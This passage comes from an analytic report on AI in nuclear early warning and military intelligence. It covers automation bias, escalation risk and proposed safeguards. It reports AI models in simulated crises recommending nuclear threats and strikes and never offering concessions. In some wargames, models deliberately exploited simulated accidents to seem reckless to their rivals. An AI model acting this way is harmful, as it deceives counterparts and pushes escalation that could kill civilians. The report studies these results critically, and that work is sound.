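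Newer AI could erode skills in a similar way. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at making diagnoses without it. In a March 2026 Defense One article, *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, the French admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, says officers must stay able to criticise what AI tells them. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users. An armed force could measure any loss of skill by regularly having staff do the work without the software and comparing the results over time. These tests would also show how well staff would cope if the software failed.

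### Authority to stop

People in the experiments could overrule the AI without penalty, but a commander may not be able to. The Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong, will our leaders know* argues that commanders who follow their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. An officer who is 60% sure that an alert is false may therefore still pass it on because doing so is safer for the officer. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about careers rather than measurements of how officers behave. In missile warning, the incentives might also work the other way, since an officer who raises a false alarm can expect questions too.

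The pace of operations can weaken a reviewer's authority even when the rules stay the same. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of a conflict, commanders have worked through their prepared targets and start demanding more. A reviewer still has the formal right to reject half of the proposed targets at that point, but doing so would make them responsible for the shortage.

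### When people ignore correct warnings

Too much distrust can be just as dangerous as too much trust, and it may be more common among soldiers than people assume in public debate. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike could cause heavy civilian harm.

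This seems to conflict with press reports, which the study also mentions, that some Israeli operators approved the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong. The study's results and the press reports could also both be accurate, because study participants know that researchers are watching them and nobody is demanding more targets from them. Approving fewer AI-recommended strikes also doesn't show that people detect the wrong ones, since a reviewer could reject good and bad recommendations equally often.

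Rejecting an AI's advice makes results worse if the AI is better than its reviewers. In a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drew up tactical plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Staff who routinely overruled that tool would probably have added mistakes.

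In warning systems, distrust often grows from experience. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. The Space Force used to get about 1,200 false tracks for each real event. At that rate, an operator who dismissed every track without looking would have been right more than 99.9% of the time, and each dismissal would have seemed to confirm the habit until the operator missed a real event. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less after it fails, even if it is normally highly reliable.

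Because of alarm fatigue, a less sensitive detector can help the whole system catch more attacks. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises so many false alarms that its operators take only half of all alarms seriously, so together they catch about 50% of attacks. If a higher threshold reduces the detector's rate to 90%, but the operators now take 90% of alarms seriously, together they catch 81%. Designers therefore need to measure how the operators respond as well as how the software performs. No armed force seems to have published such figures for its missile-warning crews.

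Automation bias can grow from experience too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators seem to learn how often a system is right, then accept or dismiss nearly all of its output on that basis without examining individual cases.

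Better software can still let fewer errors through overall, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one program errs in ten cases out of 1,000 and its reviewers catch eight of the errors, so two get through. A better program errs once in 1,000 cases, and its more complacent reviewers catch only one error in five, so fewer than one error per 1,000 cases gets through. But little of that improvement comes from the reviewers, and the armed force would be mistaken to count them as a strong second barrier.

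### What helps people catch more errors

Explanations can make people trust a system more without helping them find its mistakes. In the Israeli study, adding explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to a reader's summary in the discussion below Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, the explanations consisted of source data, and seeing them weakened participants' preference for human analysts over the AI. That is an improvement if the AI is right. The Wharton chatbot gave a short rationale with its wrong answers, and people still adopted about four in five of them. Since no group received those answers without a rationale, the study can't show whether the rationale made people more likely to adopt them.

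Whether an explanation helps people catch errors probably depends on what kind it is. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs prompt users to question an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments may get too much weight from analysts because they sound authoritative. A fluent paragraph about why a cargo looks nuclear would add to that problem, whereas a link to the manifest line that supposedly proves it would give the analyst something to check.

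Claims about a system's reliability influence trained people too. West Point cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The two advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the description were accurate. Staff who have learned to respect test results will be better reviewers if the results are honest and relevant, but easier to mislead if the tests covered only familiar conditions.

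Rewards and feedback produced the clearest improvement. In the third Wharton experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants who got neither rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Intelligence staff seldom get such prompt feedback, and may get none on a warning of nuclear attack. Shaw also describes the puzzles as a clean demonstration rather than a full picture of how people use AI elsewhere.

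Short training can help professionals, at least with a well-defined task. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts on whether images were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, although with so few analysts the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. The lesson mainly reduced false alarms, with accuracy on real images rising by 14 points, and did less to help analysts detect fakes. Because the study tested images, it is only indirect evidence about accidental errors in AI-written reports, which lack visual clues such as odd shadows or extra fingers.

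A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 80% of wrong answers, roughly the rate in the first Wharton experiment, and they err independently, both will miss 64%. If each misses 58%, the rate with rewards and feedback, both will miss about 34%. But if the second reviewer sees the same screen, has the same training and knows that a colleague has already approved the answer, the two together could miss almost as many as one person would alone. People can also be swayed by advice from another human, as they can by advice from a machine. In the aircraft experiments, cadets and the public changed their answers almost as often for a supposed human analyst as for an AI, and the analyst's advice was just as likely to be wrong.

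## How a false warning can lead to military action

An error that reviewers miss can lead to nuclear or conventional military action. A leader who believes a false missile alarm could launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack that isn't happening. A commander who believes a false intelligence report could board, intercept or strike the forces of a nuclear-armed state, which would then be responding to a real attack.

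### From launch to the last moment to respond

According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes, so both could launch under attack, before the incoming missiles land. A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the President would have less than 10 of those minutes to decide how to respond. A missile from a nearby submarine might take only 15 minutes to arrive.

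If the President has nine of the 30 minutes, the other steps take 21. That is longer than the flight of the submarine's missile, so officers would have to rush or skip some steps. The table shows one way the minutes might be divided. The flight times and the President's nine minutes fit the published estimates, but the other figures are invented.

| Minutes after launch | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
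|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket's heat | 1 | 1 |
| Warning center finishes its assessment, with radar data | 10 | 5 |
| President joins the call | 12 | 7 |
| Last moment to order launch under attack | 21 | 6 |
| Missile lands | 30 | 15 |

In the submarine case, the deadline for ordering a launch passes a minute before the President joins the call. Officers could gain a few minutes by calling before the radar data arrive, but the President would then have to decide based on data from only one kind of sensor.

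A false alarm leaves as little time to respond as a real attack, because at first nobody knows it is false. NORAD took six to eight minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm. By the table's timing, that is short enough to fit within the assessment of a land-based attack, but the assessment of a submarine attack lasts only four minutes.

Other countries face different deadlines. Soviet planners expected about eight minutes' warning of a Pershing II strike on Moscow, and SIPRI points out that neighbours such as India and Pakistan also have less time because they are so close. But India typically stores its warheads away from its launchers in peacetime, so a mistaken launch would take longer to carry out, leaving more time to discover the mistake. One leader can order a nuclear strike in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require a collective decision.

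### A false report about a nuclear-armed state

A false warning can lead to conventional military action without a fault in any nuclear system. In the case of the Chinese ship, Lillis and Cohen reported that aircraft were in the air as a result of a chatbot's mistake.

When one side acts on a false report, the other side has a real action to respond to. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have learned that armed Americans were on one of its ships. Better Chinese sensors would not have helped, because the boarding would have been real. Beijing would have had to guess why the Americans were there, and it would probably not have guessed that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

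How far such a clash might escalate depends partly on whose forces are involved. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, whereas Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them first against some non-nuclear threats. SIPRI says a state may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons if it expects to lose a conventional war. Alliances can also draw in other nuclear-armed states.

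### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

A conventional attack can look like the start of a nuclear one because armed forces use much of the same equipment for both. SIPRI calls this overlap "entanglement". American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks, and American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear weapons also practise conventional attacks on ships. Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles with either kind of warhead.

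More accurate software doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. A classifier could correctly identify an Iskander launcher without identifying the warhead. It could also correctly report that a warning satellite had stopped transmitting, but officers would still have to judge whether the attacker wanted to weaken conventional missile defences or hide a nuclear launch.

Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the "aerospace attacks" to which Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response, so damage to such equipment doesn't automatically lead to escalation. But Russia was already in a conventional war with Ukraine and could interpret the strikes as part of that war. An unexplained loss of the same radar during a crisis with the United States would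 be harder to interpret.

AI may also make governments more nervous about losing their nuclear weapons in an attack. If software can find a state's mobile launchers in satellite images, that state may want to move or use them sooner. SIPRI thinks large, varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. A false report that the enemy has located the launchers would be especially dangerous if the state already feared losing them.

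### How one side's precaution becomes the other's warning

A government that receives an uncertain warning often takes precautions, such as scattering its bombers or sending submarines to sea. These steps protect its forces, but the other side's analysts also watch for them as signs of an attack. If the other side then takes precautions of its own, the first government may see them as evidence that its warning was right.

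Whether this process dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a false alarm leads one country to raise its readiness by one step, and each country then responds to the other's increase with one half as large. The responses shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 steps, and the first country's total increase stays below about 1.33 steps. If each response is instead 1.2 times as large as the increase that prompted it, the tenth response is about six times the original step.

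AI could change the size and speed of these reactions. Software that detects small movements may prompt responses to activity nobody would have noticed before, although software that recognises routine exercises could prevent some responses. Speed matters most when the reactions are growing. Ten successive responses take five days if each takes 12 hours, but only five hours if each takes 30 minutes. Faster responses leave people less time to discover the original mistake or explain it over a hotline.

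Discovering the mistake may not end the crisis. The government that had the false alarm can stand its forces down, but the other side reacted to real bombers and may not believe that a computer error caused their launch.

### A hypothetical exchange

In this invented example, two nuclear-armed countries, Westland and Eastland, are in a tense dispute over a strait.

1. At 6:00, Westland's image software labels a column of bridge-laying trucks leaving an Eastland base as missile launchers.
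2. At 6:20, a language model combines that label with an old report that launchers at the base can carry nuclear warheads. It drafts a summary stating that "nuclear missile launchers" have left the base. A duty officer confirms that both sources exist and forwards the summary.
3. At 7:00, Westland's air force scatters its bombers, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, so that a missile strike can't destroy them all.
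4. At 7:30, Eastland's satellites detect the bombers moving. Eastland's leaders know that they have done nothing to provoke this, so they suspect an attack and send their real launchers out of the base to protect them.
5. At 8:15, a new satellite image shows Westland's analysts real launchers on the road. They conclude that the 6:00 report was correct.
6. At 9:00, Westland jams an Eastland radar to protect its patrol aircraft. The radar guides air-defence missiles, but Eastland also uses it to watch for ballistic missiles.
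7. At 9:10, sunlight on clouds sets off an infrared alert in Eastland. The crew would normally wait for the radar to confirm it, but the radar is blind and the bombers have scattered. They call Eastland's leader, who has a few minutes to decide whether to launch.

Software makes mistakes at 6:00, 6:20 and 9:10, but the detections in between are accurate. Both governments believe they are defending themselves. By 8:15 the original report has in effect come true, so checking it against new evidence makes it look more reliable. An analyst would have to go back to the 6:00 image to find the trucks.

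### The dispute over decision time

Messmer, writing for Chatham House in 2025, argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gives leaders more time to decide. SIPRI's June 2025 paper warns that AI could shorten that time and make misperception and overreaction more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar split among scholars, some of whom fear that fast machines will escalate a conflict before people can step in.

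They are partly discussing different systems. Messmer's argument is mainly about early warning. In a missile attack, the flight time fixes the deadline, so minutes that software saves can go to the leader. But software cannot detect a rocket's heat before its motor fires or make a missile rise above a distant radar's horizon sooner. In the timeline above, faster detection could save at most a minute. Faster assessment could save more. If AI cut it from nine minutes to five, the President would have 13 minutes instead of nine. But if the system saved that time by sounding the alarm on weaker evidence, the President would also face more false alarms.

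SIPRI is mainly concerned with AI outside nuclear systems, such as software that helps commanders choose what to do next. In a conventional war, commanders usually have to decide before the enemy's next move. If both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains time to think. Agahi writes that AI already sped up American forces in the 2026 war against Iran, significantly reducing the time they needed for targeting.

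Both arguments can therefore be right in the same crisis. A president might gain four minutes to assess a missile warning after losing days that could have been used to calm the conventional fighting that made the warning believable. Neither Messmer nor SIPRI measures these effects, so which is larger is a matter of judgement.

States may also give up decision time on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the British parliament and two samples of the British public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though it was inconsistent, that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. A government that automated its launch system for this reason would be unable to use any extra minutes that better early warning provided.

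### Leaders with too much information

More time may not help a leader who can't absorb the information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could overwhelm leaders with warnings, images and interpretations during a crisis, even if the information is accurate. In their hypothetical military exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as more threatening.

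Psychic numbing occurs when people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike was preferred to continuing the war by 31.6% of participants when it would kill 100,000 civilians and by 27.6% when it would kill 2 million.

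The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but total support for using one of them rose to 40%, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. People saw all the casualty figures, so their choices changed without any false information.

The participants were members of the public choosing whether to start a nuclear war, and no AI was involved, so the results don't show how a president would respond to a missile warning. They do suggest that the selection and arrangement of options can matter as much as their accuracy, which is relevant to software that prepares options for leaders. SIPRI likewise warns that the layout and phrasing of a system's output can push a leader towards escalation even if the system recommends nothing. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*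 (2026) adds that AI decision support can introduce new biases along with its promised speed and precision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in such situations. The largest such test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

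In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state on which of five options to choose: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear option in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Anthropic's Claude never recommended it.

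The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not see this variation. The more consistent models were not always more restrained. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

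The share of nuclear options also varied with the country the models were advising. Averaged over all the models, it was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be appropriate.

The part of the benchmark closest to a false warning adds two sentences, one saying that the state's survival is in danger and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. This suggests that an alarming but false sentence could influence some models' advice, though only modestly in this format.

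In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 multi-turn games. At least one side carried out limited strikes with tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

In 86% of Payne's games, the program simulated at least one accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model could see that the change was accidental. As after a mistaken strike, the other side saw the action but not its cause. Models sometimes recognised the danger, and in one game Claude suggested that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations" and chose to de-escalate. In other games, models tried to take advantage of an accident by letting the rival think they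 were reckless.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen extreme but less severe nuclear actions. An online commentary, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its headline from this ratio and focuses on the accident rule. Three cases are too few to support the ratio, and it also depends on how often the program was set to cause accidents.

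Deadlines had a strong effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines limited how many turns the model had left to win, but not how long it had to think, so this result does not show that short decision times make AI advice more dangerous. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so something else in them may have contributed.

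In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which one country had nuclear weapons, the other could not retaliate, and launching always won. In one version, the country was already certain to win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs of this version when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate was 93% when the model was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

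All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | What the model had to do | Results for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a nuclear-armed state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another model | Tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that launching always wins | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

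These percentages depend on the rules, the available options and what counts as winning, so they don't estimate how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. Companies have since released newer models, and an armed force would add its own instructions, documents and restrictions.

In the simulations, a model's advice changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as the language it reasoned in or whether someone asked again, which is a good reason to test any system repeatedly before an official uses it. No leaders took part, so the simulations can't show whether leaders would follow the advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent. They do cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than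 national-security experts.

The simulations also leave out the most useful response to a doubtful warning, which is to ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues did not include this option, and Payne's accidents changed actions rather than sensor readings. A better test for early warning would give models both true and false reports and measure how often they advise checking before acting. The test would also need to include the people who receive the advice, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests.

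### Why most errors stop short of war

The strongest evidence for optimism is that officers have doubted false missile alarms since 1960 and that officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. Leaders also have a powerful reason to wait, because launching on a false alarm invites a real attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies finding that nuclear-armed states are less likely to go to war and that crises involving them are more likely to end without violence. They note that other researchers, with arguably better methods, question such results.

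A large nuclear power also loses less by waiting than one would expect from the timeline. SIPRI expects key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to survive a first strike, at least in the near term. A president who waited past the last moment to launch under attack might lose missiles in their silos, but could still retaliate from submarines at sea.

The Soviet Union built Perimetr, also called Dead Hand, to retaliate after an attack had landed. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. A false satellite alert alone would not have met those conditions.

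Deterrence protects less well against a false alarm than against a deliberate attack. It works by persuading leaders that starting a nuclear war would be disastrous. Leaders who believe missiles are already on their way think the war has started, and may see only a choice between using their weapons and losing them. Payne points out that leaders' restraint may also be more fragile than the peaceful record suggests.

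The exchange between Westland and Eastland shows how much the risk of an error escalating depends on the level of tension. Six more steps followed the mislabelled trucks. If each had a one-in-five chance of following from the one before, about one such error in 16,000 would lead to the leader's decision. If a crisis raised each chance to one in two, about one in 64 would.

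## Checking a warning before anyone acts on it

Westland's mislabelled trucks would have done no harm if an analyst had gone back to the 6:00 image before the bombers took off. Armed forces already use some checks of this kind, and researchers have proposed others for warnings that AI helps to produce. Each check misses some errors and takes some time. A check that takes an hour is useless against a missile that lands in 30 minutes, but the delay does little harm when analysts are trying to find out what a slow ship is carrying.

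### Two kinds of sensor

The main check in American missile warning is dual phenomenology, which uses both infrared satellites and radars to catch errors that affect only one of them. It does not catch the misidentification of a real object. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a hot exhaust and a solid body, so both kinds of sensor would have confirmed it. The check also misses faults later in the system, like the faulty chip that put false missiles on SAC's screens in June 1980. Waiting for the radar data takes several minutes, which may be too long if the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

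The check also works only where both kinds of sensor cover the same area. Hayes quotes the scale in STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, which rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75% of a threat area. If infrared and radar each covered 75%, they might overlap on only half of the area. In practice, infrared satellites probably cover nearly all of it, so radar coverage determines where the check works.

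For regional warning, the instruction specifies two infrared satellites that view the same area from different angles. Together they can locate a rocket's exhaust in three dimensions, with no added delay because they observe at the same time. Sunlight that a cloud reflects towards one satellite will usually miss the other, so a second view could have exposed the 1983 error even though both satellites rely on the same physics. A second view would not help with a large fire, because both satellites would detect its heat.

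People also check the alerts, but not necessarily all of them. Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* reports that the United States can automate some notices of short-range launches that threaten neither it nor its allies, while long-range launches and direct threats require human analysis. If software mistook a long-range missile for a short-range one, the notice might therefore go out without review by anyone who could correct the mistake. A regional crew that releases a false report must cancel it immediately by data message and by voice. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew can shut down its transmitting equipment. These steps limit the damage unless someone has already acted on a report.

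### China's warning system

China probably doesn't require confirmation by two kinds of sensor, according to Richter and Tom (2026) in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. China has the equipment for such a check. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that Chinese radars and infrared satellites can detect incoming missiles early enough for China to retaliate before they land.

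The evidence comes from what Chinese officers and engineers publish. A 2020 military textbook calls for rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, but contains very little about false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections. More recently, an office director at the rocket force's research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

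When Chinese researchers do discuss false alarms, they mostly propose technical remedies. One group would combine several scans inside a "prediction gate", the small region where a real object should appear next. Like other tracking methods, this removes random noise but wouldn't remove a real object such as a research rocket. Other researchers, including some linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, merge data from several sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

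Richter and Tom acknowledge that merging sensor data makes an error in one sensor matter less, keeps the system working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection. But the merged result can hide a disagreement between the sensors, and when missiles appear to be on the way, officers may accept that result without checking whether the sensors agree.

This evidence is indirect, because research papers show what engineers are working on but operating procedures are secret. A country can merge its sensor data and still require two separate confirmations. Someone who read only DIU's request of September 2026 would also see the United States pushing to merge sensor data as fast as possible. But American officials have publicly described their two-sensor rule, and China has not described one, which is some evidence that it has none. Richter and Tom themselves say it is hard to reach high confidence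 either way.

A 2021 article in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, warned in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces would make false alarms more likely.

Richter and Tom would change their view if they saw signs that the merged verdict is only advisory, that separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. They have found few such signs so far. Separate algorithms would add a safeguard while keeping most of the speed of automation.

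Neither country can easily apply a two-sensor rule to cruise missiles and bombers, which emit much less infrared than a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom think China wants early warning of them for air defence, not to trigger nuclear retaliation. Hayes considers it "dubious" that the American system can track cruise missiles and drones well enough, even with AI.

### Several models trained on different data

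An armed force that uses AI to assess warnings could use more than one model. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests training several algorithms on different datasets, so that bad data in one set would mislead only one of them. For example, if someone had labelled a hundred forest fires as missiles in one dataset, a model trained on another would probably not classify the next fire as a missile.

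The models would still share any gap that exists in all the data. No developer has recordings of a nuclear attack, and two companies that simulate one may rely on the same intelligence estimates of the missiles. Higgins offers no evidence on how far the models' errors would differ. Pang and colleagues tested 14 infrared detectors that had all been trained on the same images, and all 14 found fewer targets on one unfamiliar set of images. This shows that using different designs is not enough to prevent shared errors, but not whether using different training data would help.

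As with two sensors, even a small overlap in two models' false alarms removes much of the protection. Developers can measure the overlap by running both models on the same harmless cases. They should measure it separately for unusual cases, since two models may judge ordinary clouds differently but make the same mistake about a falling rocket body. A program with hand-written rules might differ more from a neural network than another network would, although the rule-based methods in Fu and colleagues' tests made more errors overall.

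Somebody also has to decide what the crew should do when the models disagree. The crew could telephone the radar site instead of sounding the alarm or staying silent. Running several models adds almost no time, but the call may take minutes.

### Working with the AI switched off

Higgins also recommends that warning systems keep working without AI. Under STRATCOM's existing instruction, sensor crews read their data to the warning center by voice in a fixed format if the data lines or the central computers go down. If both main processing sites fail, a backup crew follows prewritten rules for classifying and reporting launches. Hayes thinks officers known as "walkers" probably carry information between consoles when the screens don't agree.

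A backup that has to be switched on helps only if somebody notices that the AI has failed. A model that confidently classifies sunlight as a missile appears to be working normally, so nobody would switch to the backup. The older system therefore has to run alongside the AI, with its results on display. SAC's direct sensor feeds provided this kind of check in June 1980. Running both systems requires more money and staff, but it avoids a changeover during an alarm, which could take several minutes, or longer if the crew has not practised.

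Some tasks have no manual method to fall back on. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese analyst who admitted in 2024 that people could not keep up with the satellite images used to track stealth aircraft. An agency that switched off its AI would have to search fewer images and would miss more.

### Testing on rare and unfamiliar cases

Developers have more time to test a model before it enters service, because nobody is waiting for an answer. They can replay past false alarms, such as those caused by the moonrise in 1960 and sunlit clouds in 1983, to see whether the model repeats the mistake. They can also leave a whole category of event, such as submarine launches, out of the training data and then test the model on it. The model might still recognise a missile, or at least flag the data as unfamiliar. A model that classifies such a launch as a false track with high confidence should not go into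 service.

A third method is to run the model alongside the existing system without letting anyone act on the model's output. At the rate the Space Force reported in 2023, a year-long trial would supply about 78,000 tracks, of which some 65 would be real. That is enough to measure everyday false alarms in realistic proportions, but it would provide little evidence about rare kinds of launch. None of these methods can test for an event that the testers have not imagined and that does not occur during the trial.

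The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees American intelligence agencies. Its 2025 directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, requires each agency to approve an AI system for a particular use and to keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance. An agency that expects a change in its AI to seriously disrupt another agency's work must give at least 30 days' notice.

The directive itself does not mention tests on rare cases. It adopts minimum practices from a White House framework of October 2024, and an agency can waive those practices if it reports the waiver within three days. An agency might want a waiver because it urgently needs a new tool in a crisis, but a crisis is also when the tool's input data is most likely to differ from anything used to test it.

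### An AI that argues the alarm is false

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an AI adviser that would look for reasons to disbelieve an alarm. It would learn from earlier false alarms, quickly compare each new alert with them, and argue that no attack was under way. Sankaran thinks American warning systems already process data quickly and AI would improve them only a little. But these systems don't address the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who objected that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

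In June 1980 such a program might have pointed out within seconds that the missiles appeared in only one data feed and that their number kept jumping. An officer could have confirmed both points in a minute or so. The program would do less well with a new kind of false alarm. Sankaran reports no test of the idea. Serious false alarms are too few to train on, and the plentiful everyday false tracks are the same ones an ordinary classifier learns from.

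The adviser might also argue against real warnings. A program that called every alarm of nuclear attack false would have been right every time so far, but it would be worthless because it couldn't distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. Developers would have to test the adviser on real missile launches and count how often it strongly objects. If it objects to 80% of false alarms but also to 40% of real launches, its objection only halves the odds that the alarm is real. If it objects to only 1% of real launches, its objection divides the odds by 80. A program that had learned Petrov's argument about "only five missiles" might also dismiss a small attack, and an enemy who knew this could plan one. The safest output would be a short list of facts for officers to check, since a persuasive essay could convince a leader that a real warning was false.

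Sankaran also cites Leonard Perroots, an American general who chose not to raise US readiness during the Able Archer exercise of 1983. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Sankaran treats the case as similar to Petrov's, but Perroots was responding to accurate signs that some Soviet forces had gone on alert. A program that looked for false data would have found none. Perroots needed to know why the Soviet forces were on alert.

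### Rules on sources and confidence

Written intelligence needs different checks because there is no equivalent of radar to confirm what a report says. American intelligence agencies have had common standards for analysis since 2007. The main document is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the government approved again in June 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

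Under Directive 203, analysts should describe how good their sources are, including how old the information is, and separate what the sources contain from what they themselves assume or conclude. They should also consider other explanations, especially when an unlikely event could have serious consequences. The directive assigns percentage ranges to words for probability, such as 20–45% for "unlikely", 55–80% for "likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain".

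Confidence is separate from probability because it concerns the quality of the evidence. An analyst might write that a cargo is likely to be for a nuclear plant, then add that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one manifest. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers may confuse them.

These rules catch exaggeration and hidden assumptions, and they take little extra time for an analyst who has read the sources. They are much weaker against a well-written falsehood. Directive 203 does not mention AI, and a chatbot can easily imitate the directive's prescribed form. It can call a guess "likely", give a confidence level and list two alternatives without a basis for any of them. Agencies must train their analysts in the standards every year and regularly grade samples of their reports, but the directive does not require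 a second analyst to check a report before release.

### Links to sources and labels for AI

A companion rule, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for each judgement that depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source suitable for the analysis, with its date and an identifier that lets a reader find it. This makes it easier to notice when two reports rely on the same informant. Duplicates are also a problem for STRATCOM's warning network, which sends sensor data by a fast route and a slow one. Software deletes the second copy so that nobody processes the same event twice.

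Endnotes, like a chatbot's citations, are a check only if somebody reads the source, which might take ten minutes for one important claim.

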